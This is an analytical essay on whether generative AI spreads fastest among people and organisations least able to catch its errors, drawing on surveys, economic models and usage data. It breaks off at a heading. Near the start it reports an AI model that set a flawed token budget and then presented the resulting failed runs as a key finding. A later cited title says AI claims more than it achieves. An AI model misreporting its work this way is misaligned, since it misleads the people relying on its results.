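# Whether AI Is Adopted Fastest Where Its Errors Are Least Likely to Be Caught

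## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code and analysis, some of which is wrong, and users differ considerably in how well they can spot the errors. Because AI is cheap and quick, it may spread fastest among the people and organisations least able to notice its errors. If so, undetected errors would accumulate as use grows.

The same AI error can be easy for one user to catch and hard for another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error made when Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, a cap on how much text each tested model could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about what the tested models can do.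 A researcher who has run such experiments would see the block of empty answers, suspect the settings and find the fault in a few minutes. A manager choosing a model for the office would have no means of seeing the error, and would buy a different model after reading that this one fails a fifth of the time.

### Three claims in one

The statement that people adopt AI fastest where its errors are least likely to be caught combines three claims:

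- Adoption is highest, or grows fastest, among people and organisations that are badly placed to check AI output.
- Those people and organisations catch a smaller share of its errors.
- Uncaught errors therefore concentrate among them.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Weak checkers might adopt AI eagerly but use it only for party invitations, which would cause few serious errors. They might also adopt it slowly and still account for most uncaught errors, because they miss nearly all of the errors they encounter. The inference in the last claim therefore needs its own evidence.

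The claim about catching errors needs testing, even though it looks true by definition, because researchers can seldom observe directly who checks badly. They instead observe stand-ins such as the size of a firm, a person's schooling or the lack of a professional licence, and these could easily fail to predict missed errors. For example, a two-person accountancy practice may read every line of work that a large company's staff would approve without checking.

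### The terms

*Adoption* means that a person or organisation uses AI at all. Its level is the share of a group that uses AI, and its speed is how fast that share grows. A group with a lower level can be the faster adopter, depending on how growth is measured. If one group's share rises from 5% to 10% in a year and another's rises from 50% to 60%, the first has grown faster in relative terms (100% against 20%), but the second has gained more percentage points (10 against 5).

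*Intensity of use* is how much of an adopter's work AI does. A firm where one partner tried a chatbot and a firm that uses a chatbot to draft every letter both count as adopters, so adoption figures alone provide little information about errors.

*Oversight capacity* is the knowledge, time, tools and procedures available to find errors in AI output before they do harm. It includes domain expertise, which is knowledge of the output's subject, such as law or medicine. AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, is separate from domain expertise, and a person can have one without the other.

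*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little skill when the output is easy to check and full competence when it isn't. Anyone who can do arithmetic can test a proposed solution to an equation by putting the number back in. Finding the gap in a fluent but faulty proof is harder. The paper gives the example of a student who can state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it, and who may therefore struggle to judge an argument that relies on it. Such a student may also sincerely believe that the argument makes sense, since people who can't find an error often don't know enough to suspect one.

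The *catch rate* is the share of AI errors that somebody finds and corrects before anyone relies on the output. The rest are *uncaught errors*. The catch rate can be low even where people are able to spot the errors, because they may not check the output.

Surveys usually measure how often people say they check AI output, rather than either of these. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of surveyed users said they cross-check output against external sources.

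These rates don't show how many errors people catch, because people can check and miss the error, or check only the answers that already bother them. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% volunteered that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which requires some prior knowledge. Similarly, *Alignment Debt* reports that 91.5% of users who had doubted the output's reliability checked it, against 80.8% of the rest. One of the American respondents described skipping the web search on familiar subjects, where they felt able to judge the answer themselves. A specialist may report less checking than a layperson and still catch more errors, so the share of people who say they check is a poor guide to which group misses more.

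*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It can lower a person's catch rate even when they have ample capacity to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. To measure the bias, a researcher has to separate it from ordinary human error, because a doctor who repeats the software's misreading of a slide might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a method that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The researcher records a person's own judgement, shows them the system's output, and counts the cases in which they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

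*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for the people who oversee an AI system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness alone is a modest safeguard. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but about a quarter of those who answered the question on checking said they rarely or never did it.

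### Counting uncaught errors

A short identity ties these terms together. The number of uncaught errors, U, is

U = N × a × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of tasks, a the share of them done with AI (the intensity of use), e the share of those AI tasks that contain an error, and c the catch rate. The table works it through for two firms. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
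|---|---|---|
| Tasks (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share done with AI (a) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tasks done with AI | 400 | 200 |
| Error rate (e) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Errors in the AI output | 20 | 10 |
| Catch rate (c) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 3 |
| **Uncaught errors (U)** | **2** | **7** |

The small firm uses AI half as much as the large firm but ends up with more than three times as many uncaught errors. In this example, uncaught errors concentrate among weak checkers even though they are not the heaviest users of AI. The small firm could get down to the large firm's two errors either by cutting the share of tasks it does with AI from 20% to under 6% or by raising its catch rate from 30% to 80%.

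The example gives both firms 1,000 tasks so that the comparison is not simply one of size. A real large firm has far more work than a small one, and could produce more uncaught errors in total even if it had far fewer per task. For a group of firms, the total also depends on how many of them adopt AI. The example also assumes the same error rate for both firms, although a user who knows the subject may ask better questions or avoid using AI for tasks it does badly. Finally, U counts every error equally, whether it is a misspelt name or a wrong drug dose.

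The error rate e and the catch rate c are also not independent. Some of the people whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed had checked AI output at first, then stopped because it was usually right. That is a sensible way to save time, but it reduces the gain from better AI. If the large firm's error rate halved to 2.5% and its staff checked less, so that the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, it would still have two uncaught errors.

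*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a related quantity, the share of AI work that people can afford to verify. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can check therefore widens. In terms of the identity, a rises, and c falls unless someone pays to maintain it.

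### Two traps in the records

Most evidence on AI errors comes from records, which include only the errors somebody found. In the table, a log of caught errors would show 18 for the large firm and 3 for the small one. Ranking the two firms by their logs would get the order backwards, because the firm with weaker oversight catches a smaller share of its errors. Court data on invented citations have the same limitation, since they list only the ones that a judge or an opponent noticed. Recorded errors could rise because AI is doing more damage or because more people are looking for it, and we can't tell which from the records alone.

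An experimenter can plant wrong answers among right ones and count how many people catch and how many they miss. But the results may not match what happens at work, because people in an experiment may be more watchful than usual, or less watchful if the result has no consequences for them.

The other mistake is to ignore base rates, meaning how common a group is in the whole population. Suppose small firms account for 70% of recorded AI errors. If they are also 70% of all firms, that is the share we would expect if size made no difference. If they are 90% of all firms, they are under-represented among the errors, and if they are 30%, they are heavily over-represented.

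The rate of uncaught errors can be measured against all tasks or only those done with AI, and the right choice depends on the question. In the worked example, the small firm has seven of the nine uncaught errors. Its rate across all tasks is 0.7%, three and a half times the large firm's 0.2%. Across tasks done with AI, its rate is 3.5%, seven times the large firm's 0.5%. The second ratio isolates how well each firm checks, while the first also reflects how much each uses AI. The first is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know how likely a piece of the firm's work is to be wrong. Published data rarely include the number of tasks done with AI, so many comparisons between groups rely on a guess about it.

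### Whether current models still make errors worth catching

AI output is often right on well-defined tasks but less reliable on open-ended professional work, so it matters whether errors are caught. Epoch AI has tested models on such work from its own jobs. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get and made one attempt without help. The top two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge a human employee. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. However, the group had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because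 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer releases. Again, none met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A top benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that a model's work can go unchecked.

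Other benchmarks that compare AI with human work show similar results. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators compared AI work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional had delivered. Claude Fable 5, an older model, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best system at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%, so the rate is rising quickly from a low base. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, asked models to discover a new machine-learning technique, and the best attempts reached 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved.

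These scores don't measure e for everyday use, because the tasks are long, the models worked alone, and a rubric item can fail on style as well as on fact. They do suggest that the 5% in the worked example is too low for open-ended work, where nearly every first attempt may need correction and the outcome depends almost entirely on the catch rate. The errors may also be getting harder to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple mistakes or made-up facts, so they are harder to describe. A layperson can look up a made-up fact, but spotting a badly designed experiment, like the one with the token budget, takes someone who knows how to design a good one.

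### Three views

The argument for the claim is that AI appeals most to people who cannot afford an expert, and that without one they are poorly placed to see when it is wrong. Some argue instead that AI is adopted most where people have money, skill and an easy way to check the output, so the heaviest users are also better at checking. Others accept that uncaught errors may accumulate among people without experts, but reply that imperfect AI can still leave those people better off than no expert at all. U counts only errors, so it cannot be used to make that comparison.

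The arguments from price and from easy checking could both be right, at different times. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. They also expect that as AI takes on longer and more important tasks, competition will push firms to deploy it unchecked, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

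## Why AI might spread fastest among people who cannot check it

The case for the claim rests on price and on how hard it is for a layperson to judge expert advice. It has four steps:

1. AI saves the most, relative to their means, for people who could not afford an expert.
2. Laypeople often cannot judge expert advice even after following it, so they choose by what they can see, such as the price and how fluent the answer sounds.
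3. Checking an AI answer costs a layperson far more than it costs an expert.
4. Part of the loss from a wrong answer falls on other people, so the user has less reason to avoid it.

If all four hold, the people least able to oversee AI have a strong reason to adopt it and a weak reason to check it.

### Price and access

If a lawyer charges $3,000 to handle a dispute, the fee is a month's income for a household that earns $3,000 a month and three days' income for one that earns $30,000. Both households can afford a $20 chatbot subscription, but the poorer one has far more reason to use it instead of the lawyer.

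Free help is scarce. *Access to A.I. Justice* (Simshaw, 2022) cites a 2021 survey that counted 10,479 civil legal aid lawyers in the United States, or about one for every 10,000 people with incomes below twice the federal poverty level. In a British poll of people who had sought free, independent advice, 31% had at least one problem for which they had failed to get help, were still waiting or had waited more than a month (AdviceUK, *Trusted Advice When It Matters*, 2026). AI gives these people an answer where they might otherwise have had none, rather than saving them a $3,000 fee that most would never have paid.

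Polls on health advice only partly support this step. In a survey by the health-policy research group KFF, reported by the Pennsylvania hospital association HAP, 40% of uninsured American adults used AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured adults. But when KFF asked users for their major reasons, only 19% named the cost of seeing a provider, while 65% wanted quick information or support. Similarly, in a Gallup poll described in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about three in ten users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours. Speed and convenience appeal to people of every income, so price can explain only some of the demand.

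### Advice that buyers cannot judge

A shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but legal advice is harder to judge. Someone who follows it and loses may never learn whether the advice was bad or the case was hopeless. Economists call such a service a *credence good*. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category.

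Much of the research since then concerns dishonest sellers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment anyway. Knowledge seems to protect buyers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways, but the pattern also appears among taxi passengers. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) reports on a field experiment in Athens, where drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route.

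A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from providing unnecessary service, so the worry about fraud applies to it only loosely. But its buyers still can't judge quality, and the standard model shows how that affects their choices. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) sets out a version in which a buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller can spend 6 on a treatment that fixes either kind of problem, or 2 on one that fixes only the small kind.

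If the seller is not liable for failure and the buyer cannot see which treatment she got, a self-interested seller always provides the cheap one. The buyer can work this out, so she decides on price alone. In this model, the cheap treatment solves her problem half the time and a solution is worth 10 to her, so her expected gain is 5 minus the price. She gets 1.6 if she walks away. It is therefore sensible for her to buy at a price of 3, for an expected gain of 2, even though the treatment often fails. At a price of 4 she walks away, because buying would gain her only 1 on average.

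Erlei ran the game with human buyers and language models as sellers, and the buyers behaved somewhat differently. Without liability, they were generally less willing to approach AI sellers than human ones. The exception was a set of AI sellers that had data from earlier games between humans and whose treatments the buyers could verify. These sellers attracted more buyers with their prices, then gave the cheap treatment to many who needed the expensive one. So the credence problem can deter people from using AI as well as attract them to it. However, these buyers knew that the seller could profit at their expense, which is less obvious with a subscription chatbot.

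AI can also ease the credence problem. Hilborne (2026) reports in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* that people use chatbots to check the service they get from their lawyers. If the chatbot and the lawyer disagree, the client learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one. When AdviceUK asked people what they would do if an AI tool contradicted a free advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the tool.

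### A worked decision

Even a lawyer has to do some work to check an AI answer. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, gives the example of a client charged in Kansas whose chatbot cites a promising ruling from Tennessee. Davies would have to read the ruling, find out whether Kansas courts follow the same rule and compare the facts of the two cases. The client might only find the case on the court's website and feel reassured.

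Some errors come from what the user left out. In another of Davies's examples, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract, and the chatbot points her to the right paragraph. A lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay, because she may have accepted it by email. She would not find this omission by rereading the chatbot's answer, since every sentence in it could be true.

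To illustrate how this affects the choice between the $3,000 lawyer and the $20 chatbot, suppose a wrong answer costs $10,000 and, for simplicity, the lawyer makes no costly mistakes. In this example, the layperson thinks the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. An expert with the same problem knows the true rate and can spend $50 on a check that catches 90% of errors.

| | What the layperson expects | What the layperson faces | What the expert faces |
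|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Expected loss from errors | $500 | $4,000 | $400 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| Chatbot fee | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$520** | **$4,020** | **$470** |

The layperson expects to save about $2,500 by adopting AI, but on average loses about $1,000 compared with hiring the lawyer. The expert faces $450 in losses and checking costs, plus the fee, and is right to adopt it.

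The credence problem could itself lead people to estimate AI's error rate at as low as 5%, because they judge how often AI is wrong partly by the errors they notice. If the true rate is 40%, someone who notices one error in eight will see a rate of 5%, while an expert who notices 90% of the errors will see a rate of 36%.

Underestimating the error rate also discourages checking. Suppose the layperson could catch 30% of errors by spending 20 hours reading, time worth $300. If they think the error rate is 5%, they will expect the check to save only $150 and skip it. At the true rate, it would save $1,200. A check is worth doing when the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss per error exceeds the cost of checking. With these numbers, that means an error rate above 10% for the layperson but only about 0.6% for the expert, so even an expert who thinks AI is almost always right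 has reason to check.

The chatbot is cheaper, even unchecked, if its true error rate is below about 30%. That break-even rate would fall to 3% if a wrong answer cost $100,000, and rise to about 60% if it cost $5,000. Davies cites a study of older tools in which even specialised legal research products gave wrong or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, a range that includes the 30% break-even rate. The comparison also assumes that the layperson could afford the lawyer. For someone who could not, an answer that is wrong 40% of the time may be better than no advice.

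This argument has a gap, since the expert adopts AI too. The example shows that laypeople adopt AI when they shouldn't, but it doesn't show that they adopt it faster than experts. They would do so only if they gained more from AI relative to their means or expected fewer errors than experts do.

There is little evidence that they expect few errors. According to PBS, Gallup found that only about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy. In the AdviceUK poll, 74% said they would worry about incorrect or misleading AI advice, and 71% would trust a free, independent adviser over an AI tool. AdviceUK is a network of advice services and has an interest in that result, but respondents were wary in both polls. They may still use AI despite this. In the worked example, even someone who expected a wrong answer a quarter of the time would choose the chatbot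 over the lawyer.

### Losses that fall on others

Better information would not solve the whole problem, because users don't bear the whole loss. Suppose half of the $10,000 loss falls on someone else, such as an opponent who has to pay a lawyer to answer a baseless claim. A layperson who knows the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time then expects to lose $2,000 personally, plus the $20 fee. That is less than the lawyer's $3,000, so the layperson knowingly adopts AI, even though the total expected loss is still $4,000.

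The incentive to check also weakens. The layperson's $300 check was worth doing at any error rate above 10%, but now it is worth doing only above 20%.

AI users escape more of the loss from an error when someone else pays to correct it. Clients with one question sometimes send Davies 20 pages of AI research, and if they want each argument checked, the extra hours can go on their bill. Hourly billing therefore returns the cost of checking to the person who used the AI, while a lawyer on a fixed fee would absorb it.

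### Whether people who know less about AI want it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people who understand AI less are keener on it. In four preliminary surveys, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

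The first of the seven main studies compared 27 countries. The researchers measured AI literacy with an index of AI talent, which draws on job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity, or openness to using AI, with a late 2021 Ipsos poll on whether people agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score. Adjusting for a development index that combines life expectancy, schooling and income reduced the difference to under 4 points. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows almost nothing about AI.

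The other six studies tested people directly with multiple-choice questions about AI, using either 25 questions that the researchers had developed or 17 that they had selected from questions written by AI models. The table shows the change in receptivity associated with each additional correct answer.

| Participants | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
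| 401 online workers | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 Americans, a representative sample | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | General openness to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
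| One group from a consumer panel (1,006 people across both groups) | 17 questions | Preference for AI on tasks that need human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| The other group from that panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI on tasks that do not (1–7) | +0.08 |

The link is consistent but modest. In the representative sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly scored, on average, about one point lower on the seven-point scale of preference for AI. In the study of past use, test scores alone explained about 7% of the variation in use between people. These findings are all correlations, since the researchers did not test whether teaching people about AI reduced their interest in it.

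Tully and colleagues attribute the link to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it works. Lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and in a later study they also reported more awe. In the representative sample, the sense of magic accounted for somewhere between 10% and 30% of the link. In the later study, the sense of magic and awe together could account for roughly all of the link, but the link was weaker in that study.

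Participants in that study who knew less about AI were keener on it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. This fits poorly with the argument that laypeople adopt AI because they underestimate its errors. If the finding is right, it still supports the conclusion that people who are less able to check AI are more eager to adopt it, but suggests a different reason.

The reversal in the last row of the table is also a problem. The researchers built ten pairs of tasks from an AI model's drafts, each pair in a different field. Only the first task in each pair seems to need distinctly human traits. In news reporting, the first task was writing an opinionated editorial and the second was fact-checking and verifying sources. Lower scorers were more willing than higher scorers to give AI tasks like the editorial, but less willing to give it tasks like the fact-checking. Looking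 up what the law says is closer to verifying sources than to writing an editorial, so the link may not hold for the kind of advice that matters most here.

Being open to using AI also doesn't mean that people use it. Davies cites a survey by Clio, a legal software company, in which 46% of American adults said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer, but fewer than one in four had ever asked it a legal question. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports that four in ten adults in Britain would consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor. Many of these people have presumably had no legal problem to ask about, and they may act differently when they do.

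AI literacy is also different from domain expertise, so the tests that Tully and colleagues used don't measure how well someone can check AI advice on law or medicine.

Only one of the seven studies asked about past use of AI, and a reanalysis has narrowed its result. The original study averaged five kinds of tool into one score. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) analysed writing assistants such as ChatGPT separately from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. People with lower AI literacy were clearly more likely to have tried those last four kinds of tool. The predicted share who had never used such a tool rose from 50% among people with very low literacy scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant after adjustment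 for age, income and other traits. The link was significant with the original paper's set of controls, so Inouzhe Valdes does not treat it as zero. Still, the evidence is weakest for chatbots, the tools people ask for legal and medical advice.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered uses of AI less acceptable, while people who often used generative AI considered them more acceptable. Frequent users presumably learn something about AI by using it, so the link between AI literacy and acceptance could depend on whether a test measures practical familiarity or knowledge of the risks.

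### Two-tiered legal services

Simshaw described a version of this worry in law before general-purpose chatbots were widely used. The article sorts the fears in the legal literature into three kinds of "two-tiered" system, which differ in who gets the AI.

In one scenario, human lawyers remain better than machines but cost more, so people who cannot afford a lawyer have to make do with AI. At best the AI is better than nothing, and at worst it harms people who have neither the legal nor the technical knowledge to notice. Simshaw also warns that if the public overrates these tools, support for traditional legal aid may fall, which would leave the people who depend on it without an alternative to AI.

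This comes close to the claim that AI spreads fastest where its errors go uncaught, but Simshaw also gives reasons why adoption among poorer people might be slow. Many people don't recognise that their problem is a legal one, so they never look for legal help, however low its price. Others find the legal system intimidating or are uncomfortable with technology.

Simshaw proposes "calibration", which means deciding how far to rely on AI based on the person, the legal issue and the process. An automated form might suit a confident user with a routine problem, while someone who is unsure what the problem is might need to talk to a lawyer. Simshaw also wants regulators to let lawyers and technology companies jointly test tools that current rules prohibit.

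Another fear is that AI will change very little. It may fall short of expectations, or a cautious legal profession may resist it, and the divide between those who can afford a lawyer and those who can't would remain.

The third fear is that AI will make lawyers much better, but only large firms will have the money and technical staff to use it well. Their wealthy clients would get what Simshaw calls "cyborg" lawyers, while everyone else would get worse human help and worse AI. Cheap chatbots have since given small firms and individuals access to capable AI, so access is less of a concern. But large firms can still pay people to adapt the tools and check the output.

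Simshaw regards none of these outcomes as inevitable and thinks parts of all three could come true. Poorer people would rely on AI most if human lawyers remain better than machines, but large firms would rely on it most if AI makes their lawyers better. Poorer clients would get worse service in both cases, so uncaught errors could build up among them even if they are not the heaviest users of AI.

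## Why AI might spread fastest where checking is easy and money is available

A bank and a corner shop pay the same $20 for a chatbot subscription, but the bank can do much more with it. Large, rich organisations have the data, staff and training needed to make AI useful. Liability and regulation slow adoption where errors have serious consequences, and people are most willing to give AI work they can easily check. If these explanations are right, the heaviest users of AI should also be good at checking it.

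### What it takes to put AI to work

An insurer that wants AI to process claims needs records the AI can read, a connection to the software its staff already use, and people who can recognise a bad decision. These cost far more than the AI subscription. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reviewed ten earlier papers on why organisations do or don't adopt AI. Problems with data quality or availability came up in all ten, while the wish to save money or time, which is central to the argument from price, came up in only four.

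Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces around AI. A three-person firm may find it easier to change how everyone works, but it can't spare a team to build the tools. Because all 58 companies had already adopted AI, the interviews are better evidence on what makes it valuable than on what keeps other firms from starting.

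Money can also pay for oversight. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees instead build tools that show them what the agents are doing. A small accountancy practice could hardly do the same. Yet even with these tools, a rich company full of AI experts relies on output that nobody has read in full. Money increases both how much a company uses AI and how much it can oversee, and if use grows faster, the share of errors caught could still fall.

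### Liability and regulation

Yu and Talwalkar also interviewed 16 people in the United States about why professionals do or don't use AI that is available to them. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

Participants repeatedly mentioned fear of blame. One participant from medicine, where doctors pay for expensive malpractice insurance, did not want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". A participant from law noted that some AI vendors offer to cover a law firm's losses from chatbot errors, but that the lawyer still answers to the client. People were more comfortable using AI for administrative work than for decisions about patients.

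Interview participants described AI tools for searching and sorting documents as useful in journalism, law and the public sector, but said that doctors seldom use them to go through patients' histories. A doctor who makes a mistake at this stage could face a malpractice claim, while a journalist might get a mild reprimand. But liability can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers use these tools even though missing a document could have serious legal consequences for them. Attitudes may also have changed since the interviews. One participant already saw doctors warming to AI after a hospital introduced a secure chatbot.

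Regulation can also stop an AI service from reaching the public. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes American laws against practising law without a licence, which forbid non-lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's circumstances. New York has a tick-box form for people sued over a debt, but one of the options is "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and asked a federal court to protect the scheme as free speech. The court agreed, but an appeals court threw out its order. An organisation that offered an AI tool for the same form might run a similar legal risk.

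These laws do much less to stop a defendant from asking ChatGPT about the form at home. They may therefore restrict a tool that a non-profit designed and tested for debt cases, while leaving people free to use a general chatbot that nobody has tested for that purpose.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

One public-sector participant in Yu and Talwalkar's study used AI to write spreadsheet formulas. A wrong formula was easy to notice because it didn't work when typed in. The researchers suggest that people see AI as more trustworthy where they can easily spot its errors.

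Some researchers have made it a rule to use AI where they can check the result. *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues, 2026) describes how five accessible-technology researchers at the University of Michigan, some of whom have disabilities, interviewed one another about how they use AI. They agreed to use it for low-risk tasks, such as looking up information or building prototypes, where they already knew enough to verify the result, but refused to use it for learning skills central to their research.

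The group's five researchers had thought about the question carefully enough to write a paper on it, but they still found the rule hard to apply consistently. To protect their privacy, the paper blends them into three personas. One, "Evan", always checks AI output and thoroughly knows any topic he uses it for. Yet he also turns to AI when he is short of time and really needs an expert, which is when he would be least able to check the answer.

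When checking AI's work takes a long time, people can either avoid AI or use it unchecked. Suppose a programmer and a lawyer each have a task that takes an hour by hand. AI does it instantly but gets it wrong 20% of the time. Each can run a check that catches 90% of the errors, then redo any faulty work by hand. The programmer's check is a set of automatic tests that takes 5 minutes, while the lawyer has to read the cases, which takes 45.

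With the check, the programmer spends an average of about 16 minutes on the task, and the lawyer about 56. Both still have a 2% chance of an uncaught error, compared with 20% without it. The table shows the best choice for each, depending on how much of their own time they would lose to an uncaught error. The savings are averages after subtracting the expected loss from errors.

| Cost of an uncaught error to the user | Programmer's best choice | Lawyer's best choice |
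|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | AI, unchecked (saves 48 minutes) | AI, unchecked (saves 48 minutes) |
| 4 hours | AI, checked (saves 39 minutes) | AI, unchecked (saves 12 minutes) |
| 20 hours | AI, checked (saves 20 minutes) | No AI |
| 50 hours | No AI | No AI |

With these numbers, using AI and checking it is never the lawyer's best option. If the harm from an uncaught error is equivalent to less than 5 hours of the lawyer's time, the lawyer does better to use AI without checking, and if the harm is greater, to do the work by hand. So the argument from easy checking depends on the argument from liability. When checking takes a long time, a lawyer who could lose a licence has reason to avoid AI, but someone with less to lose has reason to use it unchecked.

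### What people use AI for

If people mostly delegate what they can check, programmers should be over-represented among AI users, because they can run and test code. They are over-represented among Claude users. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their usage. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from February and found that tasks from these occupations made up 35% of use on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software, where people are much more likely to give an instruction and leave the rest to the AI.

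Programming makes up a much smaller share of ChatGPT use. Gizmodo reported that in June 2025, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and computer programming for 4.2% of all messages. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. These figures understate programming, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out company accounts and Codex, its coding product. Claude's figures probably overstate it, since Claude is popular with programmers. Programmers adopted AI early, but programming is a small part of what most people do with a chatbot.

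Much of the rest is hard to check. In the June edition, the most common output of Claude conversations outside its coding product was an explanation (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. People usually ask for an explanation of something they don't understand, so they would have trouble noticing if it were wrong.

The difference between work and private use fits the argument better. OpenAI found that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts such requests at 56% of work messages in mid-2025. Outside work, people mostly ask for information. They may be more willing to hand over tasks in their own job because they can judge the results, although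 jobs also involve more tasks that someone has to finish.

Still, ease of checking doesn't explain all delegation. When people write a blog post or article with Claude's chat product or Cowork, its product for longer tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When they write one in Claude Code, a product for programmers, the median session has a single human prompt. An article is no easier to check in one product than in another, so the design of the product, or the habits of the people who choose it, must also matter. Sales outreach and automated trading were also among the uses growing quickly in the developer interface in February, and neither has a ready equivalent of a software test.

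### Who hands over whole tasks

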